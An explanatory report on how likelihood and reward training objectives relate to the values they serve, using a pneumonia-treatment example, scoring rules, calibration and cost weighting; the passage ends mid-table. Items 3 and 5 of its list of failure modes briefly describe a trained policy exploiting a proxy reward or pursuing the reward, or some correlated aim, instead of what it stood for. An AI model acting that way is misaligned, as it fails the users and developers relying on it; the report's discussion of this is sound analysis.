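# How probabilistic training objectives relate to the values a machine learning system is meant to serve

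## Likelihood, loss and utility

To train a machine learning system, a program scores it on some data, adjusts its internal settings to improve the score slightly, and repeats this many times. The rule for computing the score is the *training objective*. For most systems in use, the objective rewards giving high probability to data that the developers have collected, such as labelled X-rays or pages of text. Developers seldom want this for its own sake. A hospital wants patients to recover, and a person who asks a chatbot a question wants a true and useful answer. This report examines when training on such an objective produces the results people want, where it fails to, and how well the proposed fixes work.

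Suppose a model reads a patient's chest X-ray and estimates a 5% chance of pneumonia, and a doctor must then decide whether to treat. The decision depends on that estimate, but also on how bad it would be to miss a case of pneumonia and how bad it would be to treat a healthy person. No amount of X-ray data can show how bad either mistake would be.

### Likelihood and loss

A *probabilistic model* assigns a probability to each possible outcome, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or, in a language model, which piece of text comes next. The *likelihood* is the probability that the model assigns to the data actually observed. For many independent observations, it is a product of many numbers below one, which soon becomes too small for a computer to handle well. Practitioners therefore use its logarithm, the *log-likelihood*, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives numerical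 stability as one reason for doing so. The *cross-entropy loss*, which training minimizes, is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the observations.

If the patient has pneumonia, the model's loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00. If not, it is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. Suppose that 5% of patients with X-rays like this one have pneumonia. Over many such patients, the model's loss averages 0.199. A model that gave them all 1% would average 0.240, and one that gave them all 20% would average 0.292. The average is lowest at 5% because this loss is a *proper scoring rule*, a way of scoring stated probabilities under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score.

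The 0.199 is the *entropy* of the outcome, the uncertainty that remains however good the model is. What a worse model pays on top of it, 0.041 for the model that gives 1%, is the *KL divergence* from the true distribution to the model. The same split holds in general. Write $p$ for the distribution the data come from and $q_\theta$ for a model with settings $\theta$. As the number of observations $N$ grows without limit,

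$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_\theta(x_i)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q_\theta(x)]$$

$$=\;-H(p)\;-\;\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta),$$

where $H(p)=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log p(x)]$ is the entropy and $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log (p(x)/q_\theta(x))]$. Training cannot change $H(p)$. So on unlimited data, the settings with the highest likelihood are the settings with the smallest KL divergence from the data distribution to the model.

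*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) reaches KL divergence by this route, through the large-data limit. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity for a finite dataset, where it is exact. But there $p$ is the empirical distribution, which puts all its probability on the examples in the dataset. A model that drove this divergence to zero would have memorized those examples, and the identity does not guarantee good predictions for a new patient.

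KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The order of the distributions matters, so it is not a true distance. From 5% to 1% it is 0.041, and from 1% to 5% it is 0.025. Maximum likelihood uses the order often called *forward KL*, which averages over the data. The penalty is large when the model gives little probability to something that occurs, and infinite when it gives none. *Reverse KL* averages over the model's own outputs, and penalizes those that the target distribution makes rare.

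### Utility and the decision

A *utility* is a number for how good the designer or user considers an outcome. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Pneumonia is also the lead example in *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), which supposes that medical ethics makes a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a correct decision has a utility of 0 and a false alarm −1, a missed case has −99. For the patient with a 5% probability of pneumonia, withholding treatment has an expected utility of −0.05 × 99 = −4.95 and treating has −0.95, so the doctor should treat. The two options have equal expected utility when $99p = 1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of pneumonia, so the threshold for treating is 1%.

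In medicine, that break-even point is called the *threshold probability*, which *How do physicians decide to treat* describes as the probability at which a physician is indifferent between treating and not treating. It varies widely with the stakes. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*. For children with uncomplicated pneumonia, *Can clinical prediction models assess antibiotic need in childhood pneumonia?* suggests that watchful waiting might be justified below a predicted risk of 10–15%, provided that families have good access to care and a plan in case the child gets worse. A 10% threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless treatment. A doctor using that threshold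 would wait at a 5% risk, while one using the 99-to-1 ratio would treat, even though both had read the X-ray correctly. Doctors may also be able to order a test. For such cases, Pauker and colleagues proposed two thresholds in 1980, according to *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats above the upper one.

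This arithmetic assumes that the predictions are *calibrated*, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the patients given a 5% probability of pneumonia, for example, about 5% have it. As Autor and colleagues set out, the best possible prediction under a strictly proper loss is the true probability, so the best predictions are calibrated. A decision maker then does best by taking the action with the highest expected utility under those predictions. This is the clearest case in which the two aims coincide. One model can serve both the doctor with the 1% threshold and the doctor with the 10% threshold, because utilities are applied only after the model has made its prediction. However, this holds only if the model has enough data and flexibility to find the true probabilities, the next patients resemble the earlier ones, and somebody applies the utilities.

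Calibration alone guarantees little about a model's usefulness. Suppose 5% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, and missing a case is 99 times as harmful as treating someone unnecessarily, so the doctor treats anyone whose risk is above 1%. A model that gives every patient a 5% risk is calibrated, but the doctor treats them all, and the average harm is 0.95, counting each unnecessary treatment as 1. A sharper model, also calibrated, gives half of the patients 0.5% and the other half 9.5%. The doctor now treats only the second half, and the average harm falls to 0.70. The cross-entropy loss also falls, from 0.199 to 0.173, so likelihood and utility improve together. But likelihood can improve without any gain in utility. If the sharper model had split the patients into equal groups at 3% and 7%, the loss would still have fallen, to 0.194, but the doctor would still have treated everyone.

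Autor and colleagues distinguish two conditions that can fail. *Internal alignment* holds when training reaches the best value of its loss. *External alignment* holds when the model, together with a decision rule, gives the human the highest expected utility. A system can be internally aligned without being externally aligned.

### Policies and rewards

Many systems act without a doctor in between. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy whose actions are pieces of text: for a prompt $x$ it gives each answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by letting it act and grading the result. The grade is the *reward*, and training raises its expected value,

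$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)].$$

Unlike the log-likelihood, which averages over collected data, this objective averages over the policy's own answers. Training therefore requires a way to grade answers, but nobody has to supply correct ones in advance.

Likelihood training and reinforcement learning push a policy towards different behaviour even when both work perfectly. Suppose that hospital records show doctors treating 60% of the patients at 5% risk. Likelihood training on those records gives a policy that also treats 60% of them. If leaving a patient who needs treatment untreated loses 99 units of utility, and treating a patient who doesn't need it loses 1, this policy loses an average of 2.55 units per patient, against 0.95 for treating everyone. The difference, 1.60, is its *regret*, the utility lost by not using the best available policy.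 Reinforcement learning with a reward equal to the utility would push the policy towards treating everyone. But the reward is only a proxy for utility. If the hospital rewarded the system for each prescription it avoided, training would push just as hard towards treating nobody, and the regret would rise to 4.00.

### How developers train a language model

Current language models go through both kinds of training. The companies that make the strongest models describe their training only in outline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports pretraining on internet text, other datasets and text from other models, followed by further training towards the values in a document that the company calls Claude's constitution. It also says that crowd workers help through "preference selection", among other tasks. Open projects give more detail, and *Olmo 3*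 (2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (adjustable settings). The table follows the training of its larger reasoning model. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| Stage | Material in Olmo 3 | What training raises |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and the like, then two rounds of about 100 billion more selected tokens | Likelihood of each next token |
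| Demonstrations | About 2.25 million prompts with example answers | Likelihood of the example answer after its prompt |
| Comparisons | 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | Likelihood of the recorded preference |
| Reinforcement learning | Roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat | Expected reward |

The first two stages share one loss. The log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so predicting a web page and imitating an example answer are the same computation on different material. Developers express their wishes by choosing that material. The Olmo team put instructions and worked reasoning into the later rounds of text prediction, and for the demonstrations it checked many of the generated answers and discarded those that failed. The model is therefore trained to match text that already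 differs from a plain record of what people write.

Developers train language models on human comparisons in one of two ways. In the older method, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, people choose between answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. The reward model is itself trained by maximum likelihood. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes fitting it to preference pairs under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a formula that converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred. The other method, direct preference optimization, fits the language model to the pairs without a separate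 reward model, and was used to train Olmo 3.

For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, the answers in each pair came from two other models and were not chosen by people. The better answer came from Qwen 3 32B, a capable open model from Alibaba, and the worse one from a much smaller model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters. When the team trained its own model further to imitate the larger model's answers, which raises their likelihood, the model got worse. Training it to prefer those same answers to the worse ones improved its results on a wide range of tests, though not on all. The smaller Olmo model rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but slipped from 94.4 to 92.4 on an easier mathematics test.

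In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a program checks each answer where it can, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem, and a second language model judges the rest. This stage takes less time than text prediction, which took about 47 of the roughly 56 days spent training the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Reinforcement learning's share is growing, however. It made up 17% of computing across the whole pipeline, excluding the generation of training data, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

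So three of the four stages maximize a likelihood and one maximizes a reward. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but argues that it is less fundamental than it looks, because some kinds of reinforcement learning can be rewritten as fitting the model to its own successful answers. Some recipes also include steps that maximize neither a likelihood nor a reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese open model built by training specialists in separate fields with demonstrations and reinforcement learning, then merging more than ten of them into one model. The merging step minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the new model to each specialist, on text that the new model writes.

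### Where the two can part

A likelihood measures how well a model fits observed data, while a utility function ranks possible outcomes by how desirable they are. A doctor who has the true probabilities and knows how good or bad each outcome would be can choose the treatment with the highest expected utility. But there are at least five ways that improving a model's likelihood can fail to improve utility.

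1. The data may not show what anyone wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, fresh from text prediction, continues with George W. Bush and then runs on into the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages as well, names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops. As a guess about how a web page might go on, the rambling version is no mistake.

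2. The loss may put the wrong price on errors. A model with limited data and capacity will be wrong somewhere, and the cross-entropy loss has its own exchange rate between one error and another. It rewarded the split into 3% and 7%, which was worth nothing to the doctor.

3. Optimization can carry a system away from the data that made its objective trustworthy. A reward model learns from comparisons between fairly ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning then searches for whatever scores highest, which may be an answer unlike any that a person ever compared. The same textbook calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". A common precaution is a KL penalty that discourages departure from the *reference model*, the model from which reward training starts.

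4. Predictions can change the outcomes they are about. Suppose a model predicts which patients will end up in intensive care, and doctors treat the ones it flags early and well. Fewer of them get worse. The next model, trained on the new records, learns that such patients are at low risk.

5. The trained system may pursue something other than its objective. Training adjusts a system by its score, and very different internal rules can earn the same score on the same data. An X-ray model could learn the look of an infected lung, or it could learn the mark of the portable scanner that nurses wheel to the sickest patients. For a system that acts on its own, the same doubt extends to its aims: a high reward in training is compatible with a policy that seeks the reward, one that seeks what the reward stood for, and one that seeks something else that happened to go along with both.

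## What a scoring rule treats as important

Cross-entropy is one of infinitely many losses that reward honest reporting of probabilities. Each loss weights errors differently, and for yes-or-no events a short formula gives the weights.

### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster states a probability $q$ that a patient has pneumonia. Write $y=1$ if the patient has it and $y=0$ if not, and $\ell(q,y)$ for the loss. If the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is $p\,\ell(q,1)+(1-p)\,\ell(q,0)$. The loss is *proper* if no report has a lower expected loss than $q=p$, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher one. The two best-known examples are the *log loss* and the *Brier loss*:

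$$\ell_{\log}(q,y)=-y\ln q-(1-y)\ln(1-q),$$

$$\ell_{\text{Brier}}(q,y)=(y-q)^2.$$

The log loss is the cross-entropy loss for a single observation. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950. Under both rules, reporting one's true beliefs gives the best expected score only if the forecast does not influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption.

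Some sensible-looking losses are not proper. Suppose the loss is the probability that the forecaster gave to the wrong answer. If the true probability is 60%, honestly reporting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.48, while reporting 100% gives 0.40, so training on this loss would push a model towards false certainty. The error rate, counting any forecast above 50% as a yes, is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same loss.

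Proper losses all come from one construction, which Leonard Savage described in 1971. Take a curve $\varphi$ over the interval from 0 to 1 that is *convex*, meaning that it never bends downwards, and draw its tangent at the reported probability $q$. The loss is the height of the curve above that tangent at the actual outcome, 0 or 1:

$$\ell(q,y)=\varphi(y)-\varphi(q)-\varphi'(q)(y-q).$$

If the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is

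$$\big[p\,\varphi(1)+(1-p)\,\varphi(0)\big]-\big[\varphi(q)+\varphi'(q)(p-q)\big].$$

The forecaster cannot change the first bracket. The second bracket is the height of the tangent above the point $p$. A convex curve lies on or above all its tangents, so this height is greatest when the tangent touches the curve at $p$, which happens when the forecaster reports $q=p$. The curve $\varphi(q)=q^2$ gives the Brier loss, and $\varphi(q)=q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)$ gives the log loss. The extra loss from reporting $q$ when the truth is $p$ is $(p-q)^2$ for Brier and the KL divergence for the log loss.

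*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proves that every proper loss has this form, apart from some technical exceptions and any amount that depends only on the outcome. Strictly proper losses come from curves with no straight stretches. The theorem also covers forecasts with more than two possible outcomes.

### Decisions as scoring rules

Suppose a doctor receives a forecast and takes whichever action would have the highest expected utility if the forecast were right. The resulting utility depends only on the forecast and the outcome, so it is a score for the forecast. The score is proper because, if the true probability is $p$, no other report can lead the doctor to a better action than $p$ does. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to treat every user of a forecast as a scoring rule.

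Every bounded proper score is also the payoff of some decision problem. Suppose the decision is which probability to name, and the payoff is the score. Someone who believes the forecast will name the same probability, so their payoff is the forecast's score. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) states this result along with its converse, that every decision problem with bounded payoffs induces a bounded proper score.

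For a doctor who can only treat or not treat, the curve $\varphi$ consists of two straight lines that meet at the treatment threshold. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 2% and 90% both lead a doctor with a 1% threshold to treat, so they receive the same score. The log loss has no upper bound, so the correspondence does not cover it, but it also comes from a decision, that of a gambler who divides a whole fortune between the two outcomes and values money by its logarithm. A gambler who stakes nothing on the outcome that happens loses the whole fortune, and the loss is infinite.

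### Which cost ratios a loss favours

With yes-or-no events, decisions between two actions are the building blocks of every proper loss. Let $c$ be the threshold for treating, and scale the costs so that a false alarm costs $c$ and a missed case $1-c$. A doctor who thinks a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm has $c=0.01$. Write $\ell_c(q,y)$ for the cost to a doctor with threshold $c$ who acts on the forecast $q$. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, a proper loss is a weighted sum of these costs:

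$$\ell(q,y)=\int_0^1 \ell_c(q,y)\,w(c)\,dc,\qquad w(c)=\varphi''(c).$$

The weight $w(c)$ measures how sharply the curve bends at $c$. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the idea to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966. For the Brier loss the weight is 2 at every threshold, and for the log loss it is $1/(c(1-c))$. In the Brier case, if a healthy patient receives a forecast of $q$, every doctor with a threshold $c$ below $q$ treats needlessly and incurs a loss of $c$. Weighting these losses by 2 and integrating over the thresholds gives $\int_0^q 2c\,dc=q^2$, which is the Brier loss.

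A developer who trains on the Brier loss is in effect serving a population of doctors whose treatment thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The log loss gives more weight to extreme thresholds, with a weight of 101 at 1% and 4 at 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who wrote that the log loss implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously" and called that value judgment unacceptable. Whether he is right depends on who will use the forecasts, because for a doctor with a 1% threshold, the difference between a risk of 0.5% and one of 2% decides the treatment.

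Both losses are also symmetric, giving a threshold of 1% the same weight as one of 99%. Half the weight therefore goes to thresholds above 50%, which suit people who consider a false alarm worse than a missed case, as few doctors would with pneumonia.

### Two forecasters

Suppose a clinic's patients fall into four groups of equal size, with true risks of 0%, 2%, 40% and 60%. Forecaster A cannot tell the two low-risk groups apart and reports 1% for both, but reports the true risks for the other two. Forecaster B reports the true risks for the low-risk groups, but 50% for both of the others. The table compares them with a forecaster who reports the true risk for every group and one who reports the clinic's average risk, 25.5%, for every patient. Lower numbers are better.

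| | A | B | True risks | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.190 |
| Log loss | 0.365 | 0.371 | 0.361 | 0.568 |
| Cost if a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm | 0.745 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.745 |
| Cost if the two are equally bad | 0.205 | 0.255 | 0.205 | 0.255 |

Harm is averaged per patient and measured in units of one false alarm. A does better than B on both standard losses. But A's forecasts are useless to a doctor who thinks a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, because acting on them does 0.745 units of harm, the same as treating everybody. For that doctor, B's forecasts are as good as the true risks. If the two mistakes are equally bad, A's forecasts are as good as the true risks and B's are useless.

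The weights explain why A wins. A's forecasts lead to worse decisions than the true risks would only for thresholds between 0 and 2%, while B's do so only for thresholds between 40% and 60%. B's range is ten times as wide, and its worst shortfall is also ten times as large when the two costs are scaled to add up to one. Under the Brier loss, which weights all thresholds equally, B's total shortfall is therefore 100 times A's, 0.005 against 0.00005. The log loss gives a 1% threshold 25 times the weight of a 50% one, which reduces B's total to about three times A's.

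The ranking reverses under another strictly proper loss, which puts more weight on low thresholds. This loss underlies *boosting*, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. It equals $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ if the event happens and $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ if not, and it gives a 1% threshold 127 times the weight of a 50% one. B now has the lower loss, 0.570 compared with 0.589.

Such reversals also happen with real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts from several institutions. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier loss than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But its log loss was infinite, against Dublin's 0.587, because the agency had at least once given zero probability to an outcome that occurred.

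### When the choice of loss matters

Every strictly proper loss ranks first a forecaster who reports the true risks. Gneiting and Raftery note that if a model can represent the truth, minimizing any strictly proper loss will find it as the data grow. A forecaster whose reports differ from the true risks can move up or down the ranking when the loss changes.

In some cases the rankings cannot conflict. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, prove that moving any forecast closer to the true risk, without passing it, never raises the expected value of any proper loss. So if one forecaster's reports all lie between another's and the truth, every proper loss ranks the closer forecaster at least as high. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) describes another such case, due to the economist Andrew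 Patton, in which both forecasters use their information correctly and one has all the information that the other has. A and B don't fit this second case because, although both use their information correctly, each has information that the other lacks.

Developers can check for disagreement by plotting the average loss from each forecaster's errors at every threshold. If one curve is lower throughout, that forecaster is better for every user and under every proper loss. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the US weather agency's curve for flare forecasts was lower throughout than the Korean one. If the curves cross, the developer has to decide which thresholds matter. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) advises people who know how serious each kind of error is for them to use a score that reflects this, and to choose the score before looking at the data. Hospitals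 often know this only roughly. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) derive a version of the log loss for them that weights errors by seriousness and averages performance over a plausible range of disease rates, instead of over every threshold from 0 to 1.

### Does calibration protect everyone?

One reply is that the choice of loss hardly matters if the forecasts are calibrated, since anyone can then treat them as true probabilities and apply their own utilities. A theorem supports this reply, and Kleinberg and colleagues show why a good score alone would not be enough.

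In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, half of a long series of events happen. A forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time has a Brier loss of 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Somebody must bet for or against each event. A bet for the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it does not, and a bet against has the opposite payoffs. Someone who is always told 50% will bet for every event and earn 0.40 per bet on average, while someone who trusts the forecaster will earn only 0.30. For any bounded proper score, Kleinberg and colleagues construct a forecaster who does no worse on that score than somebody who always reports the average frequency, but who leaves some user with less utility.

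The forecaster in the betting example is badly calibrated, because events given a probability of 100% happen only 80% of the time. If utilities lie between −1 and 1, a user who follows the forecasts instead of the average frequency loses at most four times the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so perfectly calibrated forecasts cannot cause such a loss. In 1997, Foster and Vohra proved the stronger result that forecasts are calibrated exactly when no user who trusts them could gain by systematically swapping one action for another.

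But A and B are both perfectly calibrated. Exactly 1% of the patients to whom A gives 1% have pneumonia, as do half of those to whom B gives 50%. The theorem promises only that no doctor is worse off with such a forecast than with none, and this holds for both forecasters. A still doesn't separate the patients whom the doctor with the 1% threshold needs to tell apart.

Real models are only approximately calibrated, and how much this harms a decision depends on the decision. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who says 40% on days when the chance of rain is really 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The average error is 20 percentage points, but a person who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% makes the same choices as they would with the true probabilities. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which a tiny error leads to bad decisions.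 On half of all days the forecast is 50.01% and it never rains, and on the other half it is 49.99% and it always rains. These forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of a calibrated forecast of 50%, yet the same person makes the wrong choice every day.

Calibration is also hard to verify. If a model gives every patient a slightly different probability, each probability occurs only once, and a single outcome shows very little about whether 41.37% was correct. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure of miscalibration can both limit the loss of every user who takes the forecasts at face value and approach zero on growing samples from a calibrated model. Its solution is for users to round the forecasts before acting, so that many cases share each value. But the rounding has to be fine enough for the decision.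 Rounding to the nearest 5% would erase B's distinction between 0 and 2%.

### One forecaster for many losses

*Omniprediction* asks for more than calibration. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, introduced it for cases where developers do not know the eventual loss, or where one forecast has to inform several decisions. The chance that a person has an infectious disease, for example, might bear both on whether to go for a walk and on whether to work in a nursing home. Take a family $\mathcal{L}$ of losses and a benchmark class $\mathcal{C}$ of decision rules, such as all the rules that some simple kind of model can express. A forecaster $f$ is an *omnipredictor* if, for every loss $\ell$ in the family,

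$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,k_\ell(f(x)))]\;\le\;\min_{h\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,h(x))]+\varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is what the forecaster knows about the case, $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for error, and $k_\ell(q)$ is the best action if the true probability is $q$. Anyone whose loss belongs to the family can act on the forecasts as if they were true and do almost as well as they would with the best benchmark rule for that loss. If the benchmark rules include "treat everyone outside the zero-risk group", A is not an omnipredictor for doctors with a 1% threshold.

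Recalibrating an ordinary model afterwards does not generally produce an omnipredictor. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which the best straight line between the patients to treat and those to leave alone runs in a different direction for each cost ratio. A linear model that has learned one direction has lost information needed for the others. They instead propose *multicalibration*, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. A fails this test if the zero-risk patients count as a group, because it gives them 1% and none of them is ill. Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibrated forecasts are omnipredictors for all convex losses whose slopes stay within a fixed limit. Later work has extended the guarantee, and *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes algorithms that handle any finite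 collection of bounded losses.

An omnipredictor's guarantee is only as strong as the benchmark rules it is compared with. Casacuberta and colleagues consider an event that happens exactly when a string of random bits contains an odd number of ones, with benchmark rules that each look at one bit. No single bit helps predict the event, so a forecaster who always says 50% is an omnipredictor, even though the whole string determines the outcome. A second forecaster who says 50% for even strings and 100% for odd ones is also an omnipredictor, because those forecasts are closer to the truth. But its forecasts average 75%, while the event happens only 50% of the time. An omnipredictor can support good decisions and still be a poor guide to how many cases to expect. Casacuberta and colleagues also prove that a forecaster needs a form of calibration to predict correctly how much each user will gain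 over the benchmark rules.

Most of these results concern yes-or-no events. According to *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026), researchers have only recently begun to study omniprediction for more than two outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a forecaster can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still serve some users badly. For two outcomes, the threshold scores generate every proper score, but they also prove that for four or more, no family of simple scores with finitely many parameters can do this. A language model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens, so its log loss has no equally simple breakdown into cost ratios.

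## Whether costs belong in training or in the decision afterwards

A developer who knows how bad each kind of error is can build that knowledge into the training loss, so that the model makes fewer of the worst errors. Alternatively, the developer can train the model on an ordinary loss and account for the severity of errors when somebody acts on the forecast. Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s about whether scientists should weigh the consequences of being wrong or leave that to the people who use their results.

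### Rudner and Jeffrey

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists have to weigh the consequences themselves:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
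5. So value judgements are part of a scientist's job.

The claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner did not rely on the more familiar point that scientists choose which problems to study, because opponents could reply that these choices come before the science begins.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses must make value judgements, but denied that accepting them is a scientist's job:

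1. The cost of wrongly accepting a hypothesis depends on what people then do.
2. People use the same hypothesis in many decisions, with different costs.
3. So no single verdict can be right for all of them.
4. Scientists should therefore report a probability and let each user apply their own costs.

Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet injecting pet monkeys but not for a doctor injecting children. If the scientist testing the batch applies the doctor's standard to everyone, the vet can't use vaccine that was safe enough for monkeys.

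Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and so has already judged the evidence for it strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his view does not resemble ordinary science, in which physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

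A developer who trains on cross-entropy and leaves the costs until later is following Jeffrey. Rudner's objection still partly applies, because a model with limited data reports an estimate, not the true probability, and the choice of loss affects where that estimate is most accurate. His conclusion is also harder to avoid when the form of the advice is restricted. For example, a forecaster who may answer only yes or no has to consider some costs when choosing between them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion, partly by generalizing his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results.

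### Weighting the loss

A common way to build costs into training is to multiply the loss on some cases by a weight. If a missed case of pneumonia is $w$ times as bad as a false alarm, the *cost-weighted cross-entropy* of a forecast $q$ is

$$\ell_w(q,y)=-w\,y\ln q-(1-y)\ln(1-q),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. If the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is $-wp\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$. This is lowest where $wp/q=(1-p)/(1-q)$, so the best output is

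$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

With a weight of 99, the odds given by the best output are 99 times the patient's true odds of having pneumonia. A patient with a 5% risk has true odds of 1 to 19, so the best output corresponds to odds of 99 to 19, or about 84%. For a patient with a 1% risk, the best output is 50%. A hospital that treats everyone whose output is above 50% therefore treats exactly the patients whose true risk is above 1%, which is the right threshold for these costs.

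The weighted loss is not proper, because when the true risk is 5%, a forecast of 5% does not minimize the expected loss. But anyone who knows the weight can undo the distortion by dividing the forecast's odds by 99, or reproduce it by multiplying an ordinary model's odds by 99. If both models had learned the true risks, they would lead to the same treatments.

With more than two diagnoses, the distortion is sometimes permanent. Developers can use a more general loss that puts a separate cost on each way of confusing one disease with another. If two diseases have the same costs, the best output depends only on their combined probability, so nobody can recover their individual probabilities from it.

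### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues argue that weighting the loss can also make a model learn less. They distinguish between learning which patients are at higher risk and choosing what to output given what the model has learned. The weighted loss gives the right output whatever the model has learned, but it changes how much the loss falls when the model learns something new, which they call the incentive to learn.

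Suppose a model cannot yet tell apart two equally large groups of patients, with true risks of 30% and 70%. Under ordinary cross-entropy, learning to separate them reduces the loss on these patients by 12%. With 99-to-1 weights, it reduces the loss by only 6%, because the best output changes little, from 99% for everyone to 97.7% for the lower-risk group and 99.6% for the higher-risk group. If only missed cases count, the best output is 100% for everyone, and learning to separate the groups does not reduce the loss at all.

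At low risks the effect reverses. If the two groups have risks of 0.5% and 1.5%, separating them reduces the ordinary loss by 2.4% and the weighted loss by 5.0%. A doctor with a 1% threshold needs to tell these groups apart, so weighting seems to direct learning where it is useful. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive is stronger at extreme probabilities, and that weighting might help where the early stages of learning are easy. The theory alone does not determine which effect is larger in practice.

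They tested this on chest X-rays with a deep neural network. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In each main experiment, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They trained one set of models on the weighted loss and another on ordinary cross-entropy, then adjusted the second set's outputs with the formula above. They ran each procedure five times and scored both on the weighted loss and on what they call classification utility, which gives credit for each correct final classification and 99 times as much for the emphasized class. The table shows averages over the five runs.

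| Emphasized class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, later adjustment | Reduction | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
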